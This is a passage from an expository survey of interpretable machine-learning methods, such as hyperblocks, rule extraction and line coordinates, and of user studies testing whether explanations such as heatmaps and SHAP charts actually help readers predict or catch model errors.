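| x₁ | 1 | 60° | 0.50 | (0.50, 0.87) |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 0° | 0.80 | (1.30, 0.87) |
| x₃ | 1.2 | 90° | 0 | (1.30, 2.07) |
| x₄ | 1 | 45° | 0.71 | (2.01, 2.77) |

The chain ends at about 2.01 on the horizontal axis. If the threshold is 1.8, the case belongs to the class on the right. (A negative weight needs an angle above 90°, so that its segment leans left. The written steps in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* take the absolute value first, which would lose the sign, but the justification that follows uses signed weights.)

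To build a classifier, a program draws all the cases, flips one class below the axis so that the two classes overlap less, and searches for angles that separate the endpoints. According to the survey, this left only one malignant case on the wrong side in the Wisconsin breast-cancer data. On images of handwritten digits, the method reduced the pixels used from 484 to 249, while accuracy fell from 95.17% to 94.83%.

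The drawing is easy to misread because only a segment's movement to the right affects the class, not its length. In the example, the longest segment belongs to x₃, which has no influence on the class because its axis is vertical.

Angles are also an unreliable guide to importance. They come from the weights, so they change with the units of measurement, just as the tilt of the line differed between decimetres and metres. The survey marks certain angles in its breast-cancer picture as the most informative, which is defensible there because all nine scores run from 1 to 10.

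A GLC-L drawing preserves every value of a case, but the endpoint that decides the class is a weighted sum. The survey itself calls such a sum a quasi-explanation when the attributes differ in kind. A later version, GLC-nL, handles curved class boundaries by adding segments for squared values or for a case's similarity to certain stored cases. Similarity to a stored case is even further than a weighted sum from anything a doctor measures.

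### Replacing the line with steps

Kovalerchuk and colleagues propose making a linear model readable by replacing its straight boundary with a staircase. Each step becomes a rule about ranges of the original attributes, in their original units.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 10, and a case belongs to class 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 10. A staircase of ten steps approximates this boundary with ten rules, such as "if x₁ is between 3 and 4 and x₂ is above 6.5, the case belongs to class 1". A reader can apply these rules without adding x₁ to x₂. If the cases are spread evenly, a staircase of k steps misclassifies 1/(4k) of them, so ten rules get 2.5% of cases wrong and 25 rules get 1% wrong.

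The number of rules grows quickly with the number of attributes. For the nine breast-cancer scores, the same method divides eight into ten values each and sets a threshold on the ninth for every combination, which gives up to 100 million rules for 683 patients. Many of these rules could be merged, and most would never apply to anyone, but the full set has far too many for a person to read.

The survey's answer is to generate only the rule that applies to the current case. A doctor then sees one short rule per case, and can judge the model by checking the rules for a random sample of cases. If all 50 rules in a sample make sense, the doctor can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of similar cases get a rule that doesn't.

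A single rule also doesn't show how the attributes trade off. The doctor in the example sees that x₂ must be above 6.5, but not that this threshold falls as x₁ rises. The rule gives no medical reason for 6.5 either, because the number still comes from the weighted sum.

### Three rectangles for breast cancer

Instead of converting a linear model, a program can look for rules in the data. Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe a search in Shifted Paired Coordinates, which draw each pair of attributes as a small scatter plot. It produced this rule for the breast-cancer data:

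If (x₈, x₉) is inside rectangle R₁ and (x₆, x₇) is outside both R₂ and R₃, the case belongs to the red class. Otherwise it belongs to the blue class.

A rectangle in a scatter plot only sets a lower and an upper limit on each of two attributes, so the whole rule consists of at most 12 limits on four of the nine scores. A doctor could apply it by hand. The "otherwise" in the rule assigns every remaining combination of scores to the blue class, including combinations that no patient in the data had.

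The rule classifies 93.60% of the cases correctly, which means about 44 errors. The program searched for the rule and measured its accuracy on the same cases, so this is not a held-out figure. The search also covered many possible rules. The plot needs an even number of axes, and there are 945 ways to pair ten axes, with further choices in where to draw the rectangles. Among so many rules, some will fit a given set of patients well partly by luck, so accuracy on new patients would probably be lower.

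Simpler rules do about as well when measured the same way. Hayes and Kovalerchuk (2023), in *Parallel Coordinates for Discovery of Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, report that the rule "benign if x₆ < 3" classifies 91.22% of all cases correctly. Adding the condition x₈ < 4 raises this to 93.85%, and adding x₅ < 6 raises it to 94.58%. The rule with two thresholds is more accurate than the three rectangles, which suggests that these data are easy to classify and provide little evidence about the merits of paired plots.

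### Rules that bound every attribute

Kovalerchuk and Hayes (2021), in *Discovering Interpretable Machine Learning Models in Parallel Coordinates*, introduced a more systematic way to find rules. Their building block is the hyperblock, which sets a lower limit m and an upper limit M for each attribute. A case x is inside the block if

mᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Mᵢ for every attribute i

In parallel coordinates, a hyperblock looks like a band across the axes, and a case is in the block if its line stays within the band at every axis.

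The basic algorithm starts with a tiny block around each case. It then takes two blocks of the same class, forms the smallest block that contains both, and keeps it if no case of another class falls inside. For example, the benign cases (1, 2) and (3, 3) merge into a block from 1 to 3 on the first attribute and from 2 to 3 on the second. If there is a malignant case at (2, 5), this block cannot merge with a benign case at (4, 6), because the larger block would contain the malignant case.

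Each branch of a decision tree is also a hyperblock. In the branch x₁ > 5, x₂ < 6, x₃ > 2, for example, each interval runs from the tested value to one end of the scale. A set of hyperblocks can express more than a single tree because the blocks can lie anywhere and don't have to share a first test, as the branches of a tree do.

Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*, shortened the rules. Their program widens each interval to the full scale, and if no case of another class enters the block, the rule can drop that attribute. The program also deletes blocks whose cases larger blocks already cover. The table counts each remaining interval as one condition.

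| Study and data | Blocks | Conditions | Accuracy | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Kovalerchuk, breast cancer | 22 | 198 | 99.7% | Same as training |
| Hayes and Kovalerchuk, breast cancer | about 17 | about 155 | 93.6–97.6% | Held out |
| Snyder and colleagues, breast cancer | 9.8 | 28 | 96.6% | Held out |
| Snyder and colleagues, digits 2 and 7 | 44 | 749 | 98.9% | Held out |
| Snyder and colleagues, all ten digits | 2,534 | 1.43 million | 94.4% | Held out |

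The first two rows show how much testing a model on its training cases can overstate its accuracy. When all 683 cases were used for training, 22 blocks made only two errors, but some of those blocks contained a single patient. On held-out patients, accuracy ranged from 93.6% to 97.6%, depending on how the program classified cases that fell in no block.

On the breast-cancer data, making the model readable sacrifices almost no accuracy. Snyder and colleagues list accuracies of 96.91% for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), 96.33% for a support vector machine and 93.53% for a single decision tree. Their own model reaches 96.6%, or about two fewer patients classified correctly than with the random forest, though its accuracy on the ten held-out groups varied from 92.5% to 100%. An earlier set of hyperblocks reached 97.74% but needed about 339 conditions instead of 28.

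The largest benign block covers 93.2% of the benign cases with only four conditions, on x₃, x₆, x₇ and x₉. This short rule is easy to check but goes beyond what the data support. It would classify a tumour that meets the four conditions as benign even if the other five scores were all 10, because no malignant case in the training data contradicted the rule. The full block, with nine intervals, would leave that tumour unclassified. A reader who wants to know where the data support the model therefore needs both the full block and the short rule.

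### Rules about pixels

The gap is much larger for handwritten digits. Snyder and colleagues' model made 556 errors on 10,000 test images, compared with 23 for the best neural network they cite. It did beat an early linear classifier, which made about 760 errors.

Readability suffers even more than accuracy. The 2,534 blocks have an average of 564 conditions each, and each condition limits the grey value of one pixel. People recognise a 7 by its strokes, so a rule about hundreds of pixels explains the digit in terms they don't use. Such a rule is a quasi-explanation by the survey's definition, even though it is completely faithful.

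About 30% of the test images fell outside every block. For these, the program finds the most similar training images and takes a vote among them. It measures similarity by counting the attributes on which two cases nearly agree. This count is open to the same objection that Snyder and colleagues raise against ordinary distances, that a single number hides which attributes differ. A doctor can easily list the matching scores when there are only nine, but a list of matching pixels is of little use when there are 784.

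The method doesn't need all 1.43 million conditions. Full simplification took too long on all ten digits, so the researchers removed conditions mainly near the edges of the images. They could simplify fully when they used only the digits 2 and 7, and each block then had only about 17 conditions.

They also argue that their model is small compared with image networks that have 25.6 million or 138.4 million parameters. But those networks were built for colour photographs of many kinds of object. LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from 1998, has about 60,000 parameters and an error rate below 1%, so it is smaller and more accurate than the hyperblocks. The advantage of the hyperblocks is that a person can check a single decision step by step.

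Text poses a similar problem. A rule can easily set a threshold for how often the word "good" occurs in a review, but the meaning of "not good" and "good, not great" depends on word order. Adding attributes for word pairs and longer phrases makes the rules longer, and nobody has written a readable set of rules that continues a text as well as a language model does. Rudin's claim is therefore most convincing where someone has already turned the raw data into a few meaningful attributes, as the doctors did when they scored the breast-cancer cells.

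### A person chooses the rules

A program designed only to avoid errors on the training data may produce many tiny blocks. In *Boosting of Classification Models with Human-in-the-Loop Computational Visual Knowledge Discovery*, Williams and Kovalerchuk (2025) let a domain expert decide which rules to keep. Boosting normally trains a series of simple models, each focused on the cases that earlier ones got wrong. Williams and Kovalerchuk instead focus on the whole region where the classes overlap.

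In the automatic version, a first model gives each case a score. The program finds the range of scores that contains all the errors, then trains a second model on every case in that range, including those the first model got right. In a test on 100 iris flowers of two species, the first linear function made two errors. The range containing them held eight flowers, so accuracy there was only 75%. A second linear function classified all eight correctly, which raised overall accuracy to 100%. The two functions have ten parameters between them, while AdaBoost, the standard boosting method, needed 14 small trees with 56 parameters to reach the same accuracy.

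Williams and Kovalerchuk take the model's ten flowers per parameter as a sign that it isn't overfitted. But the second function has five parameters for only eight flowers. By Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem, a linear function of four attributes can perfectly separate 198 of the 256 ways to divide eight points into two classes, unless the points happen to line up. So even if the species labels in the overlap were random, such a function would have a 77% chance of fitting them perfectly. The 100% accuracy was measured on the flowers used to build the model, and the study didn't test the model on any others.

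In the interactive version, the user looks at parallel coordinates and marks intervals that contain only one class. The software turns each interval into a rule and removes the cases it covers, which may reveal new pure intervals among the rest. One rule assigns a flower to the species Virginica if its petal width is between 0.75 and 1.00 on a scale that the program has rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In centimeters, that means a petal at least 1.9 cm wide, which a botanist can measure with a ruler. The rule applies to 34 of the 50 Virginica flowers.

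Separating Virginica from Versicolor took four rounds. At the end only four flowers remained, and the user chose to let the rules misclassify two of them instead of adding rules for single flowers. This was sensible, but a different user might stop earlier or later and get a different model.

The user can also look for rules without thresholds. In all 50 flowers of the third species, Setosa, sepal length exceeds sepal width, which exceeds petal length, which exceeds petal width. This rule avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it appears only if all four attributes are in centimetres. Rescaling each attribute to run from 0 to 1 destroys the pattern.

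The rules from later rounds are harder to read than they look. A rule from the third round applies only to flowers that no rule from the first two rounds covers, so a botanist who reads it alone may apply it to the wrong ones.

### Thousands of readable rules

A random forest is an extreme example of a model that is hard to read even though its parts are simple. Each branch of each tree is a simple rule, but Li and colleagues note that such models often contain tens of thousands of rules. At 30 seconds per rule, reading 10,000 of them would take 83 hours. To know what the model predicts for a given case, the reader would still have to find the rule that applies in each tree and combine the trees' votes.

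Li and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, showing only the most common rules, leaves out rare rules that often reveal faults, even if the common ones describe most predictions well. In their example, a rare rule in a bank's model approves a credit card because the applicant has a driving licence. The model learned this rule because earlier applicants who met the same conditions usually had a good credit history and enough income.

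RuleExplorer was developed with eight experts from banks and trading companies to keep such rules visible. It shows a selection of rules as a matrix, with one row per rule and one column per attribute. When the user selects some rows, it displays more rules like them, so the user can get to every rule. To choose unusual rules, it trains a simple linear classifier to predict each rule's outcome from its conditions. A rule's anomaly score is 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to the rule's actual outcome, so a probability of 5% gives a score of 0.95.

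A high anomaly score is a reason to check a rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule is wrong. If a drug helps most patients but harms those with a rare condition, a correct rule about that condition will look anomalous. A mistake repeated across hundreds of rules, however, will look normal.

Rules may also contradict each other. Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan (2026) warn in *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* that this happens even in accurate models. Suppose one rule predicts high risk for patients over 50 with a blood pressure above 140, and another predicts low risk for patients over 50 with cholesterol below 200. Both apply to a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 and a cholesterol of 180. Each rule is clear, but a doctor who reads only one will be misled about this patient.

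Even a few rules can contradict each other. Hayes and Kovalerchuk reduced the breast-cancer model to five blocks by allowing up to 10% of the cases in a block to belong to the other class. In one of their test rounds, a mainly malignant block held 226 malignant and 25 benign cases, while a mainly benign block held 47 malignant and 439 benign cases. The data contain only 239 malignant and 444 benign cases, so at least 34 malignant and 20 benign cases must be in both blocks. A rule that gives every case the class of its block would classify at least 54 cases as both malignant and benign. Snyder and colleagues settle overlaps between their blocks by a vote, but then no single block explains the prediction.

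Andrienko and colleagues' software, RuleSense, searches for contradictions and lets experts filter rules by attribute, outcome and range of values. For example, an expert can look for rules that omit an attribute that should matter. The software also uses topic modelling, a method for finding themes in collections of text, by treating each rule as a document and each condition as a word. This can reveal groups of conditions that tend to occur together even if no single rule contains them all. The researchers applied RuleSense to a model that classifies ship movements and another that predicts the course of COVID-19.

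RuleSense can find contradictions without any labelled cases, which helps an outside auditor who may see a hospital's model but not its patients' records. Deciding which of two contradictory rules to remove is harder. In a model that votes, both may be useful, because each corrects the other's errors on different patients. RuleSense therefore changes the model only when an expert asks it to. If labelled cases are available, the expert can compare accuracy before and after the change, and can undo it. Without such cases, the expert has to rely on knowledge of the field and may delete a rule that is surprising but true.

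## Testing the picture with its readers

A doctor may understand every word of a rule such as "benign if x₆ < 3" and still apply it wrongly to the next patient. Measuring how often this happens requires an experiment with readers, because deletion and randomisation tests run on the model alone.

The easiest experiment is to ask people whether they trust or like the picture. Their answers measure only whether it is plausible. They don't depend on what the model computed, so a convincing picture of the wrong model would get the same ratings.

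### Trust in an explanation without content

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how much an explanation has to contain before people trust it. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for their mother with an app that recommends meals. The mother dislikes salad, but the app recommended one for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten got explanations that covered calories, nutritional values and the system's certainty.

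| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so even the full explanations had nothing to be faithful to. The experiment was small, all participants had a background in IT, and the explanations were sentences instead of pictures. But the result resembles that of an older experiment by Langer and colleagues at a library's copying machine. When someone asked to go first without giving a reason, 60% of people agreed. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, almost as many as for a real reason (94%).

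Empty explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, and those who saw bogus explanations of the AI's prediction followed the prediction less often. Ratings of trust can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the model.

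### Tasks with a right answer

A better test is to give readers a task and count their mistakes. Kovalerchuk and colleagues take two definitions for this from Muggleton and colleagues (2018). Let P be a definition or program, such as a set of rules, and S a group of people.

- The comprehensibility C(S, P) is the mean accuracy with which a person from S can use P to classify new cases, drawn at random from the field P covers, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again.
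- The inspection time T(S, P) is the mean time a person from S spends studying P before using it.

If nurses study a rule for 90 seconds on average and then apply it correctly to 85% of new patients, C is 0.85 and T is 90 seconds. Accountants might get a lower C for the same rule, so a score applies only to the group of readers tested. The definitions grew out of Donald Michie's demand that the best kind of machine learning should teach people something, so that those who have seen the machine's rule do better than those who have studied only the data.

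These definitions suit a readable model, where P is the model. If the explanation is separate from the model, information can be lost twice, first when the explanation approximates the model and again when readers apply the explanation. Suppose a decision tree agrees with a neural network on 80% of cases, and readers apply the tree correctly 90% of the time. If there are two classes and the readers' mistakes are independent of the tree's, the readers predict the network's output in 0.8·0.9 + 0.2·0.1 = 74% of cases. A test of such a picture should therefore compare the readers' answers with the model's output, not with the picture's own rule or the true class.

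Predicting the output for new cases is one suitable task. Others come closer to what people need a picture for:

- **Predicting a change.** Readers say what the output will do if one input changes. Shapley bars fail here by design, because two models with the same bars can respond differently to the same change.
- **Finding a planted fault.** The experimenter spoils the data or the model in a known way and counts how many readers notice.
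- **Telling right outputs from wrong ones.** Readers accept or reject each output, and the experimenter compares their decisions with the truth.

A reader who succeeds at one task may fail at another. Someone who can predict every output of a tumour classifier still needs to know something about tumours to tell which outputs are wrong.

### More trust and fewer errors caught

Suppose a model classifies 100 scans and gets 80 right. One group of radiologists sees only the model's outputs, and another also sees heatmaps.

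| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 68 | 78 |
| Outputs accepted (of 100) | 64 | 86 |

The heatmaps raise trust, since the radiologists accept 86 outputs instead of 64. They also raise the share of correct decisions from 68% to 78%, so they would look like a success if a paper reported only these two figures. But the radiologists also accept 14 wrong outputs instead of 8. Accepting every output without looking at it would have given 80 correct decisions, more than either group made.

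The radiologists' overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. The heatmaps raise accuracy by 20 percentage points when the model's output is right and lower it by 30 when the output is wrong, so they improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than 60% of the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, the same radiologists would drop from 65% to 60%. Because the mix of cases can determine whether the heatmaps appear to help, experimenters need to count errors separately for cases where the model is wrong.

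Another useful figure is the gap between how often readers accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. With the heatmaps, it falls from 70 − 40 = 30 points to 90 − 70 = 20, so they make the radiologists worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A picture that only makes people more likely to accept any output leaves little or no gap.

### Control groups and the right readers

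A group without a picture shows how well people do from the data and outputs alone, and a group with a false picture shows how much of any improvement comes from having something to look at. Suppose people predict the model's output correctly 60% of the time without a picture, 66% with a false one and 68% with the real one. The real picture adds 8 points, but only 2 of them come from its content. Eiband and colleagues recommend an empty explanation as a baseline for the same reason.

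The false picture has to look as convincing as the real one. For a heatmap, the experimenter could use one from a network with random weights, provided its colours and sharpness match those of the real one. For a bar chart, swapping the names of the attributes is enough. Each person should see only one kind of picture, because people will do better the second time they do the task.

Prior knowledge can also spoil the test. If the model is usually right and the reader can recognise a wolf, the reader will correctly predict "wolf" without using the picture. Including as many wrong outputs as right ones removes that advantage. An experiment with obvious errors would still miss another danger. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) warns that explaining a system's wrong outputs can mislead people, particularly when they can hardly judge whether an output is correct.

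The readers should come from the field where the model will be used, but experts are scarce and expensive. In the image experiments described below, participants' scores on wrong outputs had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 points. With seven per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 45 points or more. The 2025 study of a muscle-disease model had seven clinicians in all. A small group of experts can point out what is wrong with a display, but their scores are unlikely to show whether it helps. Giving each expert more cases reduces the part of the variation that is due to chance.

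### Predicting what an image network will answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, nearly apply the definition of comprehensibility to heatmaps. They recruited 1,150 people online, and the three main analyses use 723 who passed the screening. Each person studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice with new training images. During training, one group saw no heatmaps, six groups each saw heatmaps from a different method, and a control group saw maps of what generally catches the eye, computed without the network. Nobody saw a heatmap during the test, because it might have given away the answer.

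The usefulness score divides a group's accuracy by that of the group without heatmaps, so a score above 1 means that the heatmaps helped.

| | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without heatmaps | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Score of the false heatmaps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Score of Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Score of the plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
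| Score of SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |

The husky network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM made this easy to discover, and people who had trained with it correctly predicted about 82% of the network's answers. On leaves, Grad-CAM was not clearly better than no heatmap, and the plain gradient did best. On foxes, no method helped. So a result for one set of images doesn't justify using the same kind of heatmap on another.

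Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox heatmaps failed because they show where to look but not what to look for. If a heatmap marks the ears of both species, readers still don't know whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked. Heatmaps helped less when the regions were more similar, and similarity was high for every method on the foxes. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three tasks, but it agrees with the boat example, in which the viewer has to supply the concept of a mast.

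They also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their numbers don't establish this. The false heatmaps scored slightly below 1 on two tasks and slightly above 1 on the third, with about 30 people per group. A safer conclusion is that the false heatmaps didn't help, so the gain from Grad-CAM on huskies came from its content rather than from just having a heatmap to look at.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

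Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 experiments with 50 people each, again recruited online. They compared four methods. Grad-CAM draws heatmaps for an ordinary network. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image, so its heatmap shows the evidence it uses. ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with stored patches of training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. They mostly used bird species that few people can distinguish, and hid the class names, to keep people from relying on what they already knew.

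In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The last column is the gap described above, in percentage points.

| Method and images | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
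| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

On average, participants believed 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and write that explanations create trust. The experiment had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. It therefore can't show that the explanations raised belief, since people may accept 60% of any predictions. Even without a control group, the small gaps show that people could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones with these pictures.

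In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Kim and colleagues asked which class the network had chosen, participants identified it in 53.6% of the cases where the network was wrong. The heatmaps gave them some idea of the network's answer but little or no help in correcting it. Someone who picks the class with the most convincing heatmap will tend to repeat the network's mistakes.

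ProtoTree shows that people can struggle to understand a model they are supposed to read directly. Its 511 decision nodes overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so participants made only the last two decisions themselves. They still chose the correct class only 33.8% of the time. The same people answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the tree format wasn't the difficulty. But each node of ProtoTree tests whether part of a photograph is similar to a stored patch, and the model's similarity scores were almost unrelated to people's own ratings (a correlation of 0.06). The path through the tree is faithful to the model, but the model's measure of similarity doesn't match people's judgments.

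Simplifying the explanations made the experiment possible but drew criticism. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE sorts the stored patches by class and hides how strongly each one matched, which is not how many of these models work. It also considers the detailed rating questions unreliable. Colin and colleagues add that complexity is part of an explanation, so removing it for some methods makes the comparison unfair. These objections limit what the scores show about the original, more complicated displays. They don't show that people could use those displays, which Kim and colleagues simplified only after people had struggled.

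Participants liked having explanations even though the pictures hardly helped them detect errors. They would switch to a model without explanations only if its accuracy were 6.2% higher for low-risk uses and 10.9% higher for high-risk ones.

Both image experiments tested convolutional networks that newer models have replaced, so their percentages are weak evidence about current vision-language models. The experiments' tasks could still be used unchanged.

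### Data scientists and spoiled data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested charts on people who build models for a living. They first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per attribute and is therefore readable, and five used SHAP charts of a more complicated model. The researchers had built four faults into the data:

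| Fault | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| The same attribute included twice, as "Education" and "EducationNum" | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One kind of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

Participants found 11 of a possible 44 faults, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as a find. They did better on two questions that didn't involve a planted fault. Ten noticed that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight noticed that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. On average, participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump in predicted income at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

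The chart was faithful to the model, which had learned to predict higher incomes for people aged 38. The jump it showed was a sign of spoiled data, but the participant treated it as a discovery about income. The study had no comparison group working without charts, so we can't tell whether the charts made such mistakes more or less likely.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw false charts, in which rearranged names made the least important attributes look the most important. Those people had less confidence that the model was reasonable, which is reassuring. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, no more likely to voice suspicions, and no less willing to put the model into use. (They also read values off the charts equally well, but this is no surprise, because finding the third-longest bar doesn't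 require the label to be true.)

Only 5.6% of people could accurately describe the score axis of a chart for a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for a chart of the whole model. People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The additive model's charts were easier to read than the SHAP charts, which is some evidence in favor of using readable models, at least when the data is a table of named attributes.

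### Pictures that match how experts think

Andrienko, Andrienko and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, blame such failures on two mismatches between explanations and people. One is conceptual, because explanations refer to parts of the data or the algorithm, while experts think in terms such as causes and types of event. The other is quantity, because even a tree made of familiar terms may be too large to follow. Andrienko and colleagues take both points largely from Kovalerchuk and colleagues and support them with examples rather than tests on readers.

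Kaur and colleagues' results support only part of this. Most participants misunderstood importance scores, even though data scientists use the term themselves. Familiar terms alone would probably not be enough for doctors either.

As a remedy, Andrienko and colleagues propose that experts group low-level explanations into concepts they use themselves, and that a program learn this grouping and apply it to further explanations. Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, apply related ideas to predicting COVID-19 incidence and classifying ship movements. Before training, experts restructure the data into more meaningful attributes. For ships, an expert might replace thousands of recorded positions with the number of sharp turns per hour. Later, when a method explains a prediction using altered copies of a case, the experts' knowledge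 helps keep those copies realistic. The researchers report that the models agreed better with expert reasoning and that the altered copies improved. Neither result measures whether an expert can predict what the model will do.

The two stages carry different risks. If the model is trained on sharp turns per hour, that term describes what the model computes, so the explanation can be both familiar and faithful. More realistic copies can also make an explanation more faithful, because they keep the model away from inputs that never occur. But translating an explanation into experts' concepts after the fact can hide a fault in the model. Suppose a network recognises a disease by a mark from the scanner, and the display has to assign all the heat to the lesion's "border", "texture" or "size". The mark will end up under one of these headings, and the radiologist will see a sensible explanation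 of a faulty model. Such a display needs a category for whatever the experts' concepts don't cover, and it should show that category's share of the total.

Experts may also favor a familiar display for the wrong reason. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. Replacing such explanations with more human-like ones could correct this underestimate, but it could also make a poor model look good.

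Cases where the expert and the model disagree can show whether a picture is clearer or only more agreeable. Suppose an expert's own judgement matches the model's output in 85 of 100 cases. The expert could score 85% by ignoring the picture and predicting that the model will always agree with them. With a clear picture, they might correctly predict 81 of the 85 agreements and 9 of the 15 disagreements, for a total of 90%. With an agreeable one, they might predict all 85 agreements but only 1 of the 15 disagreements, for a total of 86%. The totals differ by only four percentage points, but the scores on the disagreements are 60% and 7%.

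To count these cases, the experimenter has to record each expert's judgement before showing the model's output. This also helps interpret trust ratings, because people may distrust an output simply for being unexpected. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues therefore study violated expectations alongside trust in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*
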